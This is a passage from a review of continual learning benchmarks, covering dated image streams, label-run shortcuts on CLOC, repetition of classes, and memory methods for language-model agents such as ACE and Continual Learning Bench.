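Lin and colleagues trained nine methods from scratch, and testing them on the same period as their training data raised scores by 1.7 to 2.8 points. The difference was 0.5 to 1.2 points when the methods trained only a classifier on top of a frozen pretrained network. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. This inflation is much smaller than the drops of more than 40 points that some methods showed in a single pass over CIFAR-100.

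The results in the third column weaken the objection further. A working system has no reason to hold back 30% of its labelled images, and when the networks trained on all of them, every from-scratch method scored higher on the next period than it had on the standard test. With the frozen network, the two scores differed by about half a point or less. The standard test therefore overstates how well a given network will do on later images, but in these experiments it gave a fair estimate for a system that trains on all its data.

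Accuracy falls further when the model is never updated. A classifier that Lin and colleagues trained only on the earliest labelled period scored about 90% on that period and 82% on the last one.

Forgetting was barely visible, probably because each period contains every class, so the network keeps training on all of them. EWC, which did hardly better than no protection on class-incremental CIFAR-100, came within a point of replay here, and its accuracy on earlier periods was almost the same as on the period it had just learned. The last column may hide some forgetting because it averages over later networks, which had seen more data, but a network that had lost its old knowledge would have scored far lower.

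Methods also rank differently when the data change gradually. Lin and colleagues note that GDumb does well on benchmarks with abrupt switches, although it discards its network each time. It beat ER and iCaRL in the single-pass comparison on CIFAR-100, but trailed ER by 11 points on CLEAR. Lin and colleagues found that continuing to train the existing network was always better than starting again. They also found that favouring recent images in the buffer helps. With the frozen network, this raised next-period accuracy from 89.5% to 90.9%.

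CLEAR removes the artificial order but keeps offline access, and the replay methods had a buffer as large as one full period.

### High accuracy without looking at the photograph

CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs whose locations a network has to recognise, comes from the same Flickr collection. Cai, Sener and Koltun (2021), in *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts*, built it because they thought offline benchmarks can't show how quickly a model learns. The network labelled each batch before training on it, and they scored the network only on photographs from different users. Several later studies dropped this filter and scored the network on all the photographs that came next.

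The filter matters because photographs of the same place tend to arrive together, probably because one person uploads a whole set at once. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, tested a "blind" classifier, which never receives the image and guesses the most common of the last few correct labels. It scored 17% on CLOC using the last ten labels, against about 2% for random guessing. It scored 50% on CGLM, the stream of landmark photographs, by repeating the last label, although there are 10,788 possible landmarks.

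An invented stream of twelve photographs shows how this works. The true places are Paris (P), Rome (R) and Oslo (O).

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True place | P | P | P | P | R | R | R | O | O | O | O | O |
| Guess: the last label | – | P | P | P | P | R | R | R | O | O | O | O |
| Guess: the label five photographs back | – | – | – | – | – | P | P | P | P | R | R | R |

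Repeating the last label gives nine correct answers out of eleven, because the guess is wrong only when the place changes. Repeating the label from five photographs back gives no correct answers out of seven, though in a longer stream that keeps returning to the same places, it would be right about as often as chance.

A neural network can benefit from these runs even if nobody designed it to. If it has just trained on several photographs from Paris, its output for Paris rises for every image. To test how far this can go, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which trains only the last layer of a pretrained network and only on the newest photographs. They then changed one part of it at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the next photographs and, once the stream ends, on unseen test photographs from the whole stream.

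| Training images | Layers trained | CGLM, next | CGLM, whole stream | CLOC, next | CLOC, whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | last | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest only | all | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random, from all past images | all | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt scores very well on the next photographs, although it has forgotten almost everything. The network that trained on random past images scores poorly on the next photographs but does far better than OverAdapt on the stream as a whole.

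The blind classifier's 17%, achieved without using the photographs, also makes the best earlier CLOC scores much less impressive. In the real-time tests by Ghunaim and colleagues, four of the seven methods scored less than 17%, and the best scored 20%. The comparison is rough, because those networks labelled 128 photographs at a time and so couldn't use the label immediately before each one.

Hammoud and colleagues propose testing the network a little further ahead. If $f_t$ is the network after step $t$, near-future accuracy counts the answer at that step as correct when

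$$f_t(x_{t+1+S}) = y_{t+1+S},$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ its true label and $S$ the number of photographs skipped. With $S = 0$, this is ordinary online accuracy. They choose the smallest $S$ at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, because a larger one would also let the data change more between training and testing. This gave 256 photographs for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.

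With this measure, the networks that trained on the newest photographs lost about 70 points on CGLM and at least 20 on CLOC. Those that trained on random past images scored about the same as before and were now well ahead. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed ten updates per step on CGLM and five on CLOC, CosineFC did best, with 38% and 16%. CosineFC is replay with a different final layer, which other researchers had designed for offline class-incremental learning. So an idea from the kind of benchmark being criticised did best on a realistic stream once guessing from recent labels no longer raised scores.

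The new measure has also confirmed some earlier results. Prabhu and colleagues repeated their comparison for the method that stores a feature list for each photograph and looks up the most similar ones. It kept a lead of 5 to 10 points over other methods with a frozen network, so its lead didn't come from runs of identical labels. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) almost doubled the best earlier accuracy on CLOC, both with a frozen pretrained network and with one trained from scratch. But it measured accuracy on the next photograph in the unfiltered stream, so some of the gain may come from these runs.

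Whether exploiting the runs counts as cheating depends on how soon a system receives the correct answers. If a user's photographs arrive in sets and the system learns immediately where each one was taken, repeating the last answer it received is sensible. A hospital may wait weeks for confirmation of a diagnosis, and by then the run of similar cases has ended. Skipping $S$ photographs roughly imitates that delay.

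### Real rooms in an artificial order

In *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?*, Kontogianni, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested methods on 3D scans of rooms and streets, as a robot might record them. The network has to label every point in a scan as wall, floor, chair and so on. In their benchmark, OCL-3DSS, the network starts from random weights and is trained on one class at a time. This gives 20 tasks on ScanNet, a set of about 1,200 training scans of indoor scenes.

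The table gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), in per cent, over the classes seen so far. A class's intersection over union is the number of points that both the network and the correct labels assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. MAS, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights.

| Method | After 3 tasks | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
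| Fine-tuning | 24.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| MAS | 33.7 | 22.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 |
| LwF | 41.2 | 34.1 | 17.4 | 7.8 |
| ER, storing 16% of the data | 42.2 | 36.6 | 26.8 | 35.7 |
| ER, storing 33% of the data | 43.6 | 36.4 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | – | – | – | 66.4 |

LwF almost matches replay after three or five tasks, the length of many segmentation benchmarks, but falls far behind after twenty. Even when replay stores a third of the data, it reaches less than two thirds of the joint-training score.

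OCL-3DSS uses real scans in an unrealistic order. The network passes through the rooms with labels only for walls, then again with labels only for floors. For rare classes, Kontogianni and colleagues also repeated scans until each class had about 1,200, which relaxes the single-pass rule. Joint training made 25 passes, so part of the gap between it and the continual learning methods is due to underfitting. The results for individual classes support this, since under MAS and LwF most classes scored zero even just after the network had trained on them. OCL-3DSS is therefore strong evidence that these methods fail under strict conditions, but weaker evidence about how they would perform on a robot that sees walls, floors and chairs together every day.

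The results on SemanticKITTI, the outdoor dataset, suggest how methods behave when old classes keep appearing in new data. It consists of laser scans from a moving car, and most of its nine classes, such as road, building and vegetation, appear in every scan. LwF finished at 49.1% and replay, with 11% of the data stored, at 52.5%, against 67.4% for joint training. Fine-tuning still collapsed to 3.4%. The network received labels only for the current class, but the old network could recognise roads and buildings in the new scans, so LwF had useful outputs to preserve.

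### What changes when old classes come back

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) points out that in class-incremental benchmarks, a class never returns after it disappears. In many real streams, classes do recur. A factory camera records the same common defects throughout production, and a robot repeatedly encounters the same furniture.

Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions About Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied such repetition in sequences of up to 1,000 tasks. They trained on a few randomly drawn classes in each task and always tested on all the classes in the dataset. If each task has $C$ of the $N$ classes, a class appears in a given task with probability $C/N$, so with two of CIFAR-10's ten classes per task, each class returns every five tasks on average. They used no replay and no penalty on weight changes. Their main method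 was gradient descent without momentum, the part of an update that carries over from earlier ones, and it did not update the outputs for classes absent from the current task.

On handwritten digits, with two digits per task, accuracy collapsed as usual over the first few tasks. After hundreds of tasks, most versions reached roughly the 99% accuracy of joint training. A network that knew only the current two digits would have scored about 20%, so the network must have remembered digits between the tasks that included them.

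A simple invented model explains why a stream with repetition flatters plain training. Suppose a network gets 90% on a class while the class is in the current task, and loses a twentieth of its remaining accuracy on that class with every task that leaves it out. For a class that appeared once, $k$ tasks ago, accuracy is $0.9 \times 0.95^k$, or about 7% after 50 tasks. If the class instead appears in each task with probability $p$, its last appearance was $k$ tasks ago with probability $p(1-p)^k$, and its expected accuracy is

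$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} p(1-p)^k \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.95^k = \frac{0.9\,p}{1 - 0.95\,(1-p)}.$$

This is 62% for a class that appears in one task out of ten and 15% for one that appears in one out of a hundred. In the model, the network forgets at the same rate in every case, but the benchmark without repetition makes the network look much worse. In the experiments, forgetting also slowed as the digits kept returning, which the model does not account for.

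Lesort and colleagues tested how often a class needs to return by making some CIFAR-100 classes appear much more often than others. The table shows mean accuracy (%) over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks for their narrowest network and one 16 times as wide.

| Share of tasks that contain the class | Narrowest network | 16 times wider |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 41.4 | 45.9 |
| 1% to 10% | 15.4 | 32.0 |
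| 0.1% to 1% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Less than 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Plain training is adequate for common classes but useless for rare ones, and a wider network helps most in the middle range. The accuracies are low, but joint training with the usual networks reached only 40% on CIFAR-100. Frequent classes also received more training, so their 41% accuracy doesn't show that repetition fully replaces joint training.

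Rare classes, such as an unusual defect or disease, may matter most, and the standard benchmark is more realistic for them. Lesort and colleagues replayed only the classes in the middle range, on a version of TinyImageNet with 100 classes. This beat random replay with the same amount of computation and took 21% more computation than plain training. Replaying every class would have taken 873% more.

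Another of their experiments suggests that accuracy tests exaggerate how much a network loses. They trained a network on five CIFAR-100 classes and then on unrelated tasks with scrambled pixels. Its accuracy on the five classes collapsed, even when the classes returned every five tasks. But its accuracy after one epoch of retraining on those classes fell only slowly as it trained on more unrelated tasks, and tended to rise when the classes returned regularly. The network had kept some useful knowledge that the ordinary test couldn't detect, though that knowledge doesn't help a user who needs an answer before the retraining.

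### Later benchmarks with repetition and gradual change

The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists class-incremental learning with repetition as a separate, more realistic scenario, in which a task can introduce new classes and repeat old ones. Researchers can generate such streams with a controlled amount of repetition. The survey also describes tests with "blurry" boundaries, where neighbouring tasks share classes.

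Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, argue that benchmarks probably exaggerate forgetting because repetition in natural data acts as a kind of rehearsal. They added repetition to a CIFAR benchmark in which the network first learns 50 classes and then ten further tasks, and compared methods that store no images. Their own method, Horde, trains several networks on different tasks, freezes them and combines their features. Horde needs the average features of every class in every network, but a new network has never seen most of the old classes.

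In a benchmark without repetition, Horde has to estimate the missing averages, and its accuracy depends heavily on the method of estimation, averaging 30.0% over the sequence when it filled the gaps with zeros and 55.2% when it reused the features of current images. When an old class returns, Horde can measure the average instead of estimating it. Tscheschner and colleagues report that Horde is competitive without repetition and the best of the methods they tested when classes repeat. They designed Horde for repetition, so its lead is unsurprising, but it means that a method can look ordinary on the usual benchmark and do better on a stream that repeats.

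*DRIFT* (2026) replaces the abrupt switch between tasks with a gradual one. Its data are graphs, which are networks of linked items such as papers that cite each other, and the model has to classify the items. The benchmark gives every task a centre on the time axis. If $B_i$ is the number of batches in task $i$, the centre of task $k$ is

$$\mu_k = \sum_{i<k} B_i + \frac{B_k}{2}.$$

Three tasks of 100 batches each are centred on batches 50, 150 and 250. An ordinary benchmark would switch tasks at batches 100 and 200, whereas *DRIFT* spreads the change around the centres and gives the model no signal that a new task has begun. Methods such as EWC, which act at the end of a task, therefore need a way to decide when to act.

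Streams may also change in cycles, as Korte and colleagues note. Recent tests use real dated data less often than these constructed streams, and the network-traffic study by Filat and colleagues is one of the few from 2026 that does. Its results with 30-day windows fit the mild forgetting on CLEAR, but its results with 44-day windows don't.

### When remembering everything is the wrong goal

Last accuracy counts old and new tasks equally, and researchers treat joint training on all of them as the ideal. Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that this is the right goal only if the future resembles the past. They judge a learner by its average error on the data that come next, and compare two extreme learners that use the same amount of computation. One trains on a mixture of all data so far, as replay with an unlimited buffer would. The other resets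 its weights at every task boundary and learns only the current task.

The trade-off between them depends on how long a task lasts. In simplified form, let $\Delta$ be the total extra error that the fresh learner makes before it catches up, and let $b$ be the constant extra error per step that outdated data cause in the other learner. Over a task of $n$ steps, memory lowers the average error by

$$\frac{\Delta}{n} - b.$$

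Memory helps when the task length $n$ is less than $\Delta / b$ and hurts when the task is longer. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this threshold the critical task duration. It exists only if old data mislead the learner, so that $b$ is positive. If old tasks stay relevant, memory doesn't hurt even when tasks are long. Lanzillotta and colleagues also analyse a method that trains only on a window of recent tasks, which beat both full memory and no memory in experiments with controlled data drift.

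This agrees with CLEAR, where a buffer that favoured recent images worked best. For a system that labels today's photographs, a benchmark that gives full weight to the cameras of 2004 may penalise a method for discarding information it no longer needs. Lanzillotta and colleagues limit their claim to performance on incoming data. A medical system that must still recognise a disease after years without a case has to retain old information, so the standard measure suits it better.

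### How close the dated streams come to deployment

The dated streams can answer some questions that CIFAR-100 can't, such as how fast real photographs change, but they are still fixed datasets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that CLEAR supplies the labels and task boundaries, and that the learner never affects what it sees next. A shop's recommendation system does affect the data it receives, because customers click on what it shows them.

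The labels are also unusually good. On CLOC, the photographs' own location data supply the correct answers without annotation. For CLEAR, Lin and colleagues used the image-and-text network CLIP to pick the 0.1% of photographs in each period that best matched each class, and discarded ambiguous ones. Crowd workers then removed CLIP's mistakes, about 20% of its choices. CLEAR is therefore a balanced set of clear examples, whereas a deployed system also has to handle blurred photographs, rare classes and objects outside its list. This selection may explain some of the 91% accuracy that methods reached on CLEAR with a frozen pretrained network.

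The repetition in the experiments by Lesort and colleagues is also artificial. They chose how often each class should appear and drew the classes at random, while real classes may return with the seasons or with a customer's orders. Their results show that the frequency of return matters greatly, and an operator can measure it in past records. A factory could measure the time between cases of each defect and the time inspectors take to confirm one. It could then test plain training on its records in their original order, with the same delay before each label arrives.

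## The three assumptions in tests of language models and agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose weights change with every new task. A language model can also learn in two other ways after its initial training. A program can save notes outside the model and add them to its input for later tasks, or it can keep the full record of earlier tasks in the model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. Developers mainly use these methods for agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as a web browser or a database.

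For an agent, offline data access means attempting the same practice questions several times before the test, often with the correct answers available. Unbounded memory means notes or a context that can grow without limit. Homogeneous tasks all concern the same database, website or software project.

### Several passes over the same questions

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, which keeps a "playbook" of short notes without ever changing the model's weights. ACE takes three steps for each question.

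1. The model attempts the question with the current playbook in its context.
2. The model reviews the attempt and its result, and states what to do differently.
3. The model turns this into a few notes, and ordinary code adds them to the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

In the offline setting, ACE went through a set of training questions up to five times before being tested on separate questions. In the online setting, it answered the test questions once, in order, and updated the playbook only after each answer. The table gives average scores in per cent with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated apps. The last column averages two financial analysis tests.

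| Setting | Correct answers available while learning | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Offline, up to five passes | yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| Offline, one pass | yes | 56.8 | – |
| Offline, up to five passes | no | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| Online | yes | – | 76.6 |
| Online | no | 56.1 | 72.9 |

ACE gained only 2.6 points on AppWorld when it went from one pass to five. Its score fell 1.1 points there and four to five points in finance when it moved from offline to online. These losses are small next to the drops of more than 40 points for iCaRL and BiC on CIFAR-100, and closer to those of L2P and RanPAC. The likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3.1, like the models used in L2P and RanPAC, had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

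Online ACE scores 59.5% on AppWorld when it starts with a playbook from offline training, and 56.1% when it doesn't. The main results list the 59.5%, which is slightly above the best offline score.

Access to correct answers can affect scores more than extra passes over the data. On FiNER, one of the two financial tests, online ACE scored 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each question and 67.3% when it didn't, below the 70.7% scored by the model with no playbook. Many deployed agents get no feedback on whether their answers were right.

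Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, found a larger gap between the offline and online settings. They compared ACE with their own method, MCE, in which an agent freely writes and reorganises its files of notes and code. Across five tests in finance, chemistry, medicine, law and AI safety, ACE improved on the bare model by an average of 70.7% offline and 41.1% online, and MCE by 89.1% and 74.1%.

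These are relative improvements, and the chemistry test dominates them. The bare model solved only 6% of the chemistry problems, so ACE's 18% counts as a gain of 200%. In percentage points, ACE's average gain falls from 16.7 offline to 8.3 online, and MCE's falls from 23.3 to 15.1. On the medical test, ACE scored 79.2% offline but 62.3% online, slightly below the bare model.

Repeated passes over the data don't explain why ACE lost half its gain online. On FiNER, its offline score was 71% after one pass, 69% after two and 70% at the end, against 64% online. The gap therefore comes from other differences between the settings. An online learner starts with no notes, and its score includes the questions it answered before it had learned much. If the benefit of the notes grew steadily from zero, the average benefit over the stream would be half the final benefit. The online score mostly reflects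 how quickly a system learns, while the offline score mostly reflects its final performance.

Agents can also make several attempts at one task. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve 78% of tasks within three attempts, without learning anything. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes direct retries as a baseline for agents that are said to improve themselves. Its own method, also called Hippo, runs several attempts at each task in separate copies of the environment and compares them to decide what to remember. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the method raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.2% to 72.9%. These scores are averages over eight attempts per task, so retries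 did not inflate them. But Hippo needs the copies to learn, and an agent that emails real customers can't try several versions of an email on the same customer to see which works.

The gains from notes look even larger when an agent is tested on the tasks the notes came from. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) reports that notes raised task completion by 4.4 points on one group of these tasks and 12.3 on another, and that both gains were larger than on new tasks.

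### Notes that grow with every task

Memory for image methods is measured in bytes, but that measure is not very informative for notes. In the FiNER test by Ye and colleagues, ACE's playbook grew to 79,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At about four characters per token, that is 0.3 MB, the size of a hundred CIFAR images, while DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights. The larger burden is rereading the notes at every step. On AppWorld, an agent with an ACE playbook read 366,000 tokens per task, compared with 172,000 without one. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which cut ACE's input bill by 82.6% in a test with GPT-5.1.

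A larger replay buffer usually raised accuracy on images, but more notes often don't help language models and agents. ACE's playbook grew from 12,000 tokens after one pass over the FiNER questions to 79,000 at the end with no gain in accuracy, while MCE scored 75% with 20,000 tokens. The ACE paper by Zhang and colleagues reports accuracies of 78.6%, 78.4% and 78.3% with limits of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Those runs were offline, so they don't show how a limit would affect a system that sees each question once.

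Two other studies found the same pattern. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) varied the memory budget from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and found no significant effect on any of its scores, because the agent retrieves only a small part of its store for each decision. In *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), success hardly rose beyond a moderate memory size, while the resources needed for retrieval kept increasing.

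Unlimited notes can even harm an agent's performance. Song and colleagues tested an agent that saved lessons from every success and failure and never merged or deleted any. Its performance rose at first, then fell below that of the same agent with no memory. A short benchmark could end near the peak and overstate how well such an agent would work after months of use.

Condensing the notes is risky too. Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. One step later, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of a model with no notes.

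Research has not yet settled whether a fixed memory budget lowers an agent's score compared with keeping everything. *BudgetBench* (2026) compares memory strategies at fixed context sizes. With a small model on 50 questions, it found almost no difference between a limited and a full context, but in a run with a stronger model the full context scored higher. *AgenticSTS* (2026), which tests agents with bounded memory on the card game Slay the Spire 2, does not settle the question either. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) proposes a cleaner experiment that holds constant the evidence an agent needs, adds more and more irrelevant memories, and limits how many times the agent may search them.

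### Continual Learning Bench

A stronger model can score higher on a sequence of tasks without learning anything from it. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from existing ability. They built six tasks, each a sequence of problems with a common structure that the system can discover only by working through the problems.

| Task | Instances | Hidden structure | Reward |
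|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | a fixed set of transmitters, often silent | overlap of reported and true channels |
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | where the relevant code and tests are | share of the step budget saved |
| Estimating survival in an invented disease | 20 | factors common to five biased studies | information gained over a simple average |
| Querying an unfamiliar database | 40 | disguised column names and units | share of the query budget saved |
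| Poker | 120 | the fixed strategy of each opponent | profit per hand |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | growth rates and price effects | one minus the relative error |

Each task had to leave room for improvement, have a structure shared across its instances that the model couldn't know from pretraining, and produce observations that help with later instances. Two authors reviewed every task. Two or three experts in the task's field then judged whether it was realistic, whether knowledge from early instances was useful later, and whether performance would measurably improve. Each expert spent about two hours per round of review.

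The database holds Amazon product reviews. The price column is named "prc" and stores electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The system may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after $q$ queries earns $1 - q/15$, and a wrong one earns nothing. After question 20, a simulated migration renames a table and changes some formats, so part of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

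Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its accumulated history (stateful) and again with a fresh start on every instance (stateless). If $\bar r^{\,sf}$ and $\bar r^{\,sl}$ are the average rewards in the two cases and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,sf} - \bar r^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar r^{\,sl}}.$$

On the radio task, for example, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.513 out of 1 with its full history and 0.220 without it. Its gain was therefore 0.293 / 0.780, or 38% of the possible improvement. Normalised reward uses the same formula but subtracts GPT-5.4's stateless score from every system's result, so a system also scores higher if it was better to begin with.

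In-context learning (ICL) keeps the whole history in the context. In the notepad version, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that condense the conversation when it gets long. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with 95% confidence intervals for the gain, and the cost of one run through all six.

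| System | Model | Reward (%) | Gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| ICL | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| ICL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| ICL | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
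| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 (one run) | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| ICL | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning (ICL) beats systems with dedicated memory management. With GPT-5.4, that is true of ACE and the notepad, which gained less than half as much as plain ICL, and ACE cost more than three times as much. But Mem0 matched plain ICL's gain and cost with the same model, and its lower reward is within the margin of error. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code was only 1.5 points behind. The results therefore show that it is hard to do better than keeping a full record on sequences of this length, but not that every memory system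 does worse.

The rankings also vary between tasks. ACE earned the highest reward for fixing bugs but gained almost nothing on the radio task, perhaps because general advice is less useful there than a list of transmitters. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad made the best sales forecasts, but at poker it won only 115 big blinds (the unit of the stakes) over 120 hands, while the same system without any history won 317.

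Small differences in gain may be due to chance. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateful system except Codex five times, but they ran each stateless baseline only once and subtracted that single result to calculate gain. In poker, where the cards are the same in every run, GPT-5.4 without history won between 65 and 142 big blinds, depending on which of the five systems it was running in. For individual tasks, the margins of error for gain are identical to those for reward, so they leave out the uncertainty in the baseline.

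The benchmark removes only one of the three assumptions, offline data access, because each system works through the instances once. It reports cost, but its only limit on memory is the size of the context. Its longest sequence has 120 instances, which may be too short to show the decline that Song and colleagues found in an agent with unlimited notes. It also includes no methods that update weights.

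### Learning from one family of tasks

All the instances of a task in Continual Learning Bench share a structure by design. This resembles the homogeneity that Li and colleagues criticise, but the benchmark needs it to measure learning, because experience with one instance couldn't help with the next if they had nothing in common. Many real jobs also have shared structure, since an analyst may work with the same database for years. Subtracting the stateless score also removes whatever the model could do without experience.

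The gains may still overstate what a general assistant would achieve. No run mixes the six tasks, and an assistant that handles a database question, then a poker hand, then a sales forecast would have a context full of irrelevant history. Changes within tasks, such as the database migration or a new poker opponent, suggest how mixing tasks might affect the gains. Asawa and colleagues split each gain into the part earned on the first instance after a change and the part earned on all other instances. For plain ICL with GPT-5.4 and for ACE, almost all of the gain came from the other instances, so these systems learned from repeated exposure to one situation and applied hardly any of that learning to the next.

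*Continual Learning, Not Training* (Jaglan and Barnes, 2025) tested transfer between two simulated cyberattacks. On 98 questions about the first, GPT-5-mini answered 33.7% correctly alone and 54.1% with stored notes and guidance from the larger GPT-5. With the notes unchanged, its accuracy on the second attack rose from 28% to 41%. The gain was about 20 points on the questions that produced the notes and 13 on the related set. Some of this difference may come from the larger model's guidance.

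An agent's results can improve even if it hasn't used what it learned. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents either notes that matched the current task or shuffled ones, on four research tasks about energy systems. Compared with no memory, matched notes improved Claude Sonnet's final result by 14.7 points and shuffled notes improved it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Most benchmarks that draw on one family of tasks lack this control, so a gain that any extra text would produce could be mistaken for learning.

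The order of the tasks can also make a method look better than it is. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) retested two memory methods on WebArena. In the usual order, easy tasks come first. An agent with no memory solves about 75% of the early tasks but, in some parts of the benchmark, fewer than 40% of those after number 150. ReasoningBank, which stores lessons from earlier attempts, raised the success rate by 1.5 points in this order, which could be chance, but lowered it by 4.5 points in random order. Clearer instructions and feedback for writing the lessons recovered 31% of the loss.

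Variety sometimes helps, as in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), where coding agents did better with larger stores of memories from more domains because a relevant memory was more likely to be available. Some memories misled the agents, as when one applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ project. None of these studies tests the homogeneity argument directly, which would require running the same agent on the same tasks in both a single-family stream and a mixed one.

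### Unlike tasks and weight updates

The largest weight updates happen in continued pretraining, where a developer trains an existing language model on a large new body of text instead of starting again. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) studied this for new datasets of more than 200 billion tokens. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, so the researchers raised the rate again and then lowered it gradually. The model learned more from the new data but also forgot more of the old, and the researchers tested whether replaying old data would reduce the forgetting. Korte and colleagues point out that the researchers needed more replay when the new data differed more from the old, as in the change from the Pile, a broad text collection, to German web pages.

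Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Differentiated Atomic Skill Expansion and Routing for Continual Learning*, tested smaller updates on tasks chosen to be different from one another, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their benchmark, HeteroCLBench, has 19 tasks in random order, with up to 5,000 examples per task. The tasks include mathematics, translation, code, dialogue and detecting toxic comments.

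The paper's method, TASER, freezes the model and adds a small set of trainable weights (an adapter) for each task. To size each new adapter, it briefly trains a temporary one, removes the directions that earlier adapters already cover, and bases the size on what remains. A small router then chooses which parts of the adapters process each input.

The table gives the final average score over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Negative backward transfer means forgetting. I-LoRA blends old and new adapter weights, LAMOL replays examples that the model itself generates, and MoE-LoRA and CL-MoE divide the work among four adapters.

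| Method | Average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 50.76 | −13.54 |
| EWC | 53.56 | −13.13 |
| LAMOL | 53.67 | −14.45 |
| CL-MoE | 54.69 | −15.13 |
| MoE-LoRA | 55.17 | −11.47 |
| I-LoRA | 61.82 | −1.56 |
| Replay | 62.66 | −2.03 |
| TASER | 63.31 | −0.94 |
| Joint training | 65.70 | – |

Forgetting is severe without protection, but plain replay recovers about 80% of the difference between sequential fine-tuning and joint training. TASER beats replay by only 0.65 points and may use more memory, since it can add an adapter of up to the standard size for every task. It must also store each task's data, because it trains on the data once to choose the adapter's size and again to learn the task.

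Wang and colleagues also ran TASER on 15 text-classification tasks, which are much more alike than those in HeteroCLBench. It scored 86.68, which is 0.34 points below joint training, compared with 2.39 below on HeteroCLBench. The raw scores aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and some are scored by word overlap instead of accuracy. The gaps to joint training suggest that TASER loses about two points when tasks are dissimilar, far less than the 29 that RanPAC lost on mixed image tasks. The loss also depends on the model, since with Qwen-2.5 on HeteroCLBench, TASER scored 64.65 and joint training scored 64.95, a gap about as small as on the similar tasks.

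Wang and colleagues report no single-pass runs, so HeteroCLBench can't show whether a language model loses as much performance without offline data access as an image network trained from scratch does.

Researchers also can't easily tell how new these tasks are to the model. Korte and colleagues note that the pretraining data of many large models is undisclosed, so researchers can't measure how closely a benchmark resembles that data. With Qwen-2.5, sequential fine-tuning beat several of the specialised methods, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to follow similar instructions. Continual Learning Bench reduces this problem by using an invented disease and disguised database columns, whereas HeteroCLBench takes most of its tasks from a public collection that model developers could have used for training.
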